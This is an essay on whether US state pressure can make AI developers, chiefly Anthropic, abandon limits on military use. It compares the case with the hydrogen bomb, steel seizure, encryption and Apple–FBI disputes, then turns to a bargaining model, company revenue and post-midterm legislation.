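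Governance arrangements are stronger when an official outside the company can enforce them, as in OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general. They are safer if that official doesn't also buy the company's products, because a buyer such as the Pentagon may want a model without filters. A state attorney general has little reason to want one.

Limits on military use are the safety commitments most at risk, because the government that would have to enforce them is also the customer that wants them removed. Congress could protect them better than any supplier can. If it banned the analysis of bought personal data for mass surveillance, or required a human decision before a weapon attacks, the law would apply to every supplier and to any model the government ran itself. It would also tighten existing contracts that allow "any lawful use", because the uses Congress had forbidden would no longer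 be lawful.

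## When does state pressure fail?

Even if governments pressure every developer that refuses their terms, the pressure may not work. Whether a developer gives in depends on conditions such as whether a judge can stop a penalty in time and whether the company can do without the government's business. These conditions vary between companies and from year to year, and the state's interests don't determine them.

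Four earlier American conflicts ended very differently, although the government had strong security reasons for its position in all of them.

### Four earlier conflicts

In October 1949, two months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, eight scientists led by J. Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, not to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. Six of them warned that it "might become a weapon of genocide". The commissioners also opposed a crash programme, by three votes to two. President Truman overruled both groups in January 1950, and the United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952.

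The scientists lost because they could only advise. The government owned the laboratories and kept the debate secret, so the scientists couldn't appeal to the public. It also had willing replacements, most famously Edward Teller. The physicist Hans Bethe at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, but joined after the Korean War began and after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design. That design also weakened the committee's technical objections, and Oppenheimer later called it "technically sweet". Anthropic's technical objection to autonomous weapons could also weaken if the technology improves.

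In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. Steelworkers were about to strike over pay, and he feared that the army would run short of weapons. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the President could not seize the mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Truman returned them at once, and the workers struck for 53 days.

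The steel companies won partly because the courts were willing to rule against a president in wartime, and did so within eight weeks. The ruling also depended on Congress, which in 1947 had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. The Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers thought its procedures too slow and he had not used it. Hegseth had a stronger case against Anthropic because he could cite a statute that two of three appeal judges thought applied. The steel ruling therefore protects companies mainly against officials who act without authority from Congress. The case is also a poor test of commitment, since the steel companies were fighting over wages and prices and had no objection to arming the troops.

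The US government largely retreated in the fight over encryption in the 1990s, even though it had legal authority to restrict exports. Its rules generally limited American companies to selling foreigners software with 40-bit keys, which ordinary computers could already find within days by trying every possible value. Foreign customers could buy stronger products from foreign companies, and American exporters told Congress that they were losing sales for nothing.

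In 1993 the government also tried persuasion, proposing the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. A researcher at AT&T showed the next year that users could get around the feature that gave agencies access, and few private customers wanted the chip. In 1999 an appeals panel held that source code was speech and that the export rules' limits on publishing it were unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules in January 2000, before the court could rule again.

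No single company could have given in on behalf of everyone who wrote encryption software, which probably mattered more than any one company's courage. The government also did not retreat completely. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a National Security Agency programme that cost about $250 million a year and included secretly influencing the design of commercial products to make them easier to break.

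Apple's dispute with the FBI is the closest of the four to Anthropic's. After two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, investigators could not open an iPhone that one of the attackers had used. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess passcodes without the phone erasing its data. She relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that gives courts general power to issue orders. Apple refused, arguing that the government would ask for the tool again and that criminals might get hold of it. The day before the March hearing, the FBI said that an outside party had offered a way to unlock the phone. A week later it dropped the case, and no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

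Apple had the money for a long lawsuit and customers who cared about privacy. A magistrate judge in New York had also rejected a similar request in a drug case. But in a Pew Research Center poll, 51 per cent of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38 per cent thought it should not. The pressure ended because the FBI no longer needed Apple.

| Conflict | What decided it | Did those who refused hold out? | Did the government get what it wanted? |
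|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | The President could overrule his advisers and find other scientists | Some did, while others later joined the work | Yes |
| Steel mills, 1952 | The Supreme Court ruled quickly, and no law authorised the seizure | Yes | No |
| Encryption, 1990s | Software spread, exporters lobbied, and courts began to doubt the rules | Mostly | Mostly not, though it later weakened some products in secret |
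| Apple, 2016 | The FBI found another way into the phone | Yes | It opened this phone but set no precedent |

These four cases show that a determined government doesn't always win, and they suggest what to look for in the next dispute. They can't show how often pressure fails. Suppliers that give in quietly rarely become famous, so well-known conflicts probably make refusal look more successful than it is.

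### A bargaining rule

A simple rule brings the conditions together. A company holds firm when

V > C + p × D,

where V is the value it places on the commitment, C is the value of the contract it would lose, p is the chance that the government's penalty takes effect, and D is the damage the penalty would do. V includes the staff and customers who would leave if the company broke its promise, as well as its leaders' convictions, which are hard to express in money.

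When Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February 2026, its contract was worth at most $200 million, or about 1.4 per cent of its annualised revenue of about $14 billion. Even that overstates what it stood to lose from the contract, because the Pentagon had initially committed only about $2 million. If the contract had been all that was at stake, Anthropic would have refused even if it cared only slightly about its two limits.

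The penalty mattered much more. Adevărul reports, citing Al Jazeera and Reuters, that Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in missed business. No court has confirmed this estimate. The table uses an illustrative loss of $3 billion and adds the full $200 million contract.

| Chance that the penalty takes effect | Expected penalty | The commitment must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
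| 10% | $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 50% | $1.5 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 90% | $2.7 billion | $2.9 billion |

On these figures, the chance that the penalty takes effect matters far more than the contract. Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic would have been a much harsher penalty, because it could have cut the company off from the cloud providers that run its models. Anthropic's leaders must either have valued the two limits very highly or expected a court to stop the ban, as one did a month later. We can't tell which from the refusal alone.

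This is also the rule's main weakness. If we infer V from what a company does, the rule fits any outcome, so it predicts nothing. It becomes useful when the terms on the right change and V does not. When the Commerce Department issued its export order in June 2026, Anthropic was unlikely to get quick help from a court and almost certain to be penalised for disobeying, and it obeyed. The two demands were different, since obeying in June didn't require the company to give up a safety commitment. Even so, its behaviour fits the rule better than the idea that it always resists.

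### How the conditions change the bargain

Independent courts and divided government both lower the chance that a penalty takes effect, though courts must act before the company runs out of money. Members of Congress from both parties sponsored bills to loosen the encryption rules, which made the controls look temporary. In 2026 the executive branch was also divided, with the National Security Agency reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon defended the company's exclusion in court.

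Losing the state's business does less damage to a company that has other customers. Those customers can also make the commitment more valuable to the company, if they chose it partly for that commitment. Apple had sold privacy as a feature, and foreign buyers would not have wanted encryption software if Washington held the keys.

Scarce and mobile staff could strengthen a developer in two ways. They can threaten to leave if it gives in, and they can make forcing it to comply less useful to the government. jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier developer, makes the second argument at length in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* AI companies need huge amounts of land, power and machinery, as steel mills do, but jhallard argues that they have no equivalent of a steel mill's known recipe. They depend on a few researchers whose knowledge nobody has written down, and California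 doesn't enforce the non-compete agreements that would stop those researchers from joining a rival. Many are already rich, so pay is of limited use in keeping them. Meta hired leading researchers with packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still didn't regain a place among the top American developers.

The essay then describes a scenario in which the government forces Anthropic to retrain Claude without its refusals. People work a little more slowly, three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and their teams need reorganising. Investors worry about political risk, which makes it harder for the company to pay for computing power. The government lends it money and demands board seats, but ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. Even the model the government first obtained falls behind the leading closed models within about three months.

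This is a thought experiment, so it can show how coercion might defeat itself but not how likely that is. Google kept its Pentagon contract even though several people resigned over it. I think staff's power to resist depends on what the government asks for. Retraining a model takes skilled work, and so did the software the FBI wanted from Apple. Some Apple engineers told the New York Times they might quit rather than write it. A company needs only a lawyer to delete two clauses from a contract, so staff are a much better protection against compelled development than against a change in terms of use.

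Public support gives a company more reason to keep a promise, as OpenAI found when customers and employees objected to its surveillance clause. But that support isn't essential, because Apple resisted state pressure even though most of the public opposed the company.

When a government has a ready substitute for a company's help, the company can find it easier to keep its commitments, but those commitments can also matter less. The FBI had a substitute in 2016 and the Pentagon had one in 2026, so neither needed the company that had refused to give in.

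### How Anthropic fared after refusing

Anthropic's revenue grew quickly after the designation. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* puts third-quarter revenue at about $16.96 billion, 47 per cent more than in the second quarter. These figures imply that revenue more than doubled, from roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.5 billion in the second, which was the first full quarter after the Pentagon excluded the company.

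The Indian Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 the year before. More than 1,900 of them each brought in at least $1 million. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

This growth doesn't disprove the claim of billions in lost business, because the company might have grown faster without the designation. A loss of $2 billion would be about 6 per cent of what Anthropic earned from January to September. That is a serious sum, but other things clearly affected its sales more. Zvi, who thought the third quarter disappointing by Anthropic's standards, blames unpopular models, customers' concerns about how Fable retains data, and strong competition from OpenAI. Anthropic's refusal may also have won it some business, since customers were leaving ChatGPT over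 OpenAI's Pentagon deal, but nobody has separated this effect from the general growth in demand.

State pressure also failed to deter investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, above the range it had first proposed. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total raised, including private sales, at more than $107 billion. The private buyers included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, all of which have agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The ban that Hegseth announced in February would have barred them from doing any business with Anthropic.

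Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, 17 per cent above the offer price. The next morning Emil Michael told CNBC that the company was still a supply-chain risk, and the stock traded around $87 before the market opened. It had already fallen from the previous day's high of $115.10, so his remarks may have had little to do with the drop. Freedom Bunker quotes Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, complaining that this was "maybe not the day to be on CNBC". Once many Americans own a company's shares, directly or through funds, officials who damage it may have to answer to some of their own supporters.

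The penalty did so little visible harm mainly because it reached only a small part of Anthropic's market. The September ruling doesn't bar the company's products from the federal government as a whole, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report. A bank or software company with no military work can ignore the designation.

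Ben Thompson, who argued in March that the government could not tolerate Anthropic's position, also discussed in Stratechery why government is not the primary customer for technology companies. In the early 1960s, the American government bought nearly every integrated circuit made, so a chip maker could hardly have ignored its wishes. A frontier developer, by contrast, spreads the high cost of training a model over millions of private users and thousands of firms. It can do without government orders, while the state needs those private customers to help pay for the models it wants.

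Thompson thought the rapid growth of Anthropic's business made a compromise with the government more important, and the bargaining rule explains why he could be right. As a company grows, a government contract of fixed size matters less to it, but a regulatory penalty aimed at its whole business can do more damage. An export order that stopped all of Anthropic's sales would have cost it nearly five times as much per day in the autumn as in February.

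### Congress after the midterms

The elections of 3 November 2026 divided the government again. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law-firm briefing, reports that Democrats had won at least 255 seats in the House of Representatives and, with allied independents, at least 55 in the Senate. They take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Adam Smith, in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, says the committee's Democrats will make oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts with private companies, their first priority. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) adds that Democrats intend to review contracting decisions from the administration's first two years.

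Oversight could change the bargaining before any law passes. Officials who may have to explain an exclusion under oath and hand over the related emails have a reason to prepare a better case or choose a milder penalty. But a committee can't overturn the designation, and Hegseth could decide that keeping control of military AI is worth a hostile hearing.

New laws will be harder to get. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points to Trump's veto, the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and divisions among Democrats. Democrats were about five votes short of 60 on the counts available in mid-November. They would need about 35 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate to override a veto if every member voted. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely, but doesn't believe AI decided many votes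 outside certain local races and ballot measures. Voters approved more than 30 measures to restrict data centres, which is a sign of anger at the industry but not necessarily of interest in military contracts.

Several bills would turn limits like Anthropic's into law. The closest match, Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act of March 2026, would ban weapons that kill without human authorisation, ban the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance, and keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026). Newsmax also reports that Representative Sam Liccardo tried to amend the Defense Production Act so that agencies could not retaliate against a technology company for limiting how customers use its products. The amendment failed on party lines the same month. If the new majority revived it and it became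 law, it would protect a developer's freedom to refuse without requiring Congress to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

A milder proposal has advanced further, with Republican support. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the military would have to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system and shut it down, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. AI could not make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep human authority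 over lethal force.

These rules are looser than Anthropic's limit because they require that a person be able to intervene, but apparently not that a person approve each attack. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than some of the Democrats' separate bills. An "any lawful use" contract would therefore still allow some of what Anthropic refuses to do. The House version does less on these issues. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists a programme for reporting AI incidents among the bill's technology provisions.

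Even the milder rules may not become law soon. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill in July, citing the war with Iran and the amount of spending. Greenberg Traurig reports that committee staff are negotiating a compromise, but both versions of the bill expire on 3 January unless Congress passes a defence bill first. Democratic committee chairs would then start again and could put stricter limits in the new bill, which a president would be reluctant to veto. Trump did veto the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him.

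Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building institutions that depend on autonomy. In a memorandum published on 3 December, it set milestones for creating an Autonomous Warfare Command by next October, though support in Congress looks uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If the command opens, a four-star officer will have a strong interest in arguing against the kind of limit Slotkin proposes.

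### What if the government keeps trying?

Anthropic kept its two limits in 2026, but one refusal is weak evidence that a commitment will last, because the government can keep trying. If a company has a 90 per cent chance of holding firm each time, it is more likely than not to have given in after seven attempts. With a 99 per cent chance, that takes 69 attempts. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. In practice, a victory in court can make the next attempt less likely, and a defeat can make it more dangerous.

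A company can weaken its protections under state pressure without openly breaking a promise. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new British users after the UK government secretly demanded access to encrypted data, though it did not build the access it had refused to build for the FBI.

The government can also raise the penalty until a company cannot afford to refuse. In 2008 a secret American court rejected Yahoo's challenge to the government's demands for users' communications. According to documents the government released in 2014, officials then asked for a fine of $250,000 a day that would double every week, and Yahoo complied. Ten weeks of refusal would have cost it nearly $1.8 billion. The bargaining rule favours the state whenever the law does not limit the penalty, because a penalty that keeps doubling eventually exceeds any finite value a company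 places on its commitment.

Higher stakes could remove the other conditions as well. jhallard assumes throughout that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the law, use emergency powers and take whatever it considers critical. That is not always true, since Truman was highly motivated in 1952 and lost. But he lost partly because Congress had not backed him, and Congress can change its mind quickly when frightened. It passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI-assisted attack on a city, or a sudden Chinese lead, might lead both parties to support new powers that a court would then have to enforce.

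This is a good reason not to treat a company's refusal as a permanent safeguard, but refusal can still achieve something because some delays change what happens afterwards. By the time the government might have won the argument over encryption, people around the world were already using strong encryption software that officials could not recall. A frontier developer's limits are easier to reverse, because the company or its successor can delete them at any time. Congress could make them harder to reverse by writing them into law, in which case the developer's own limits would only need to last until then.
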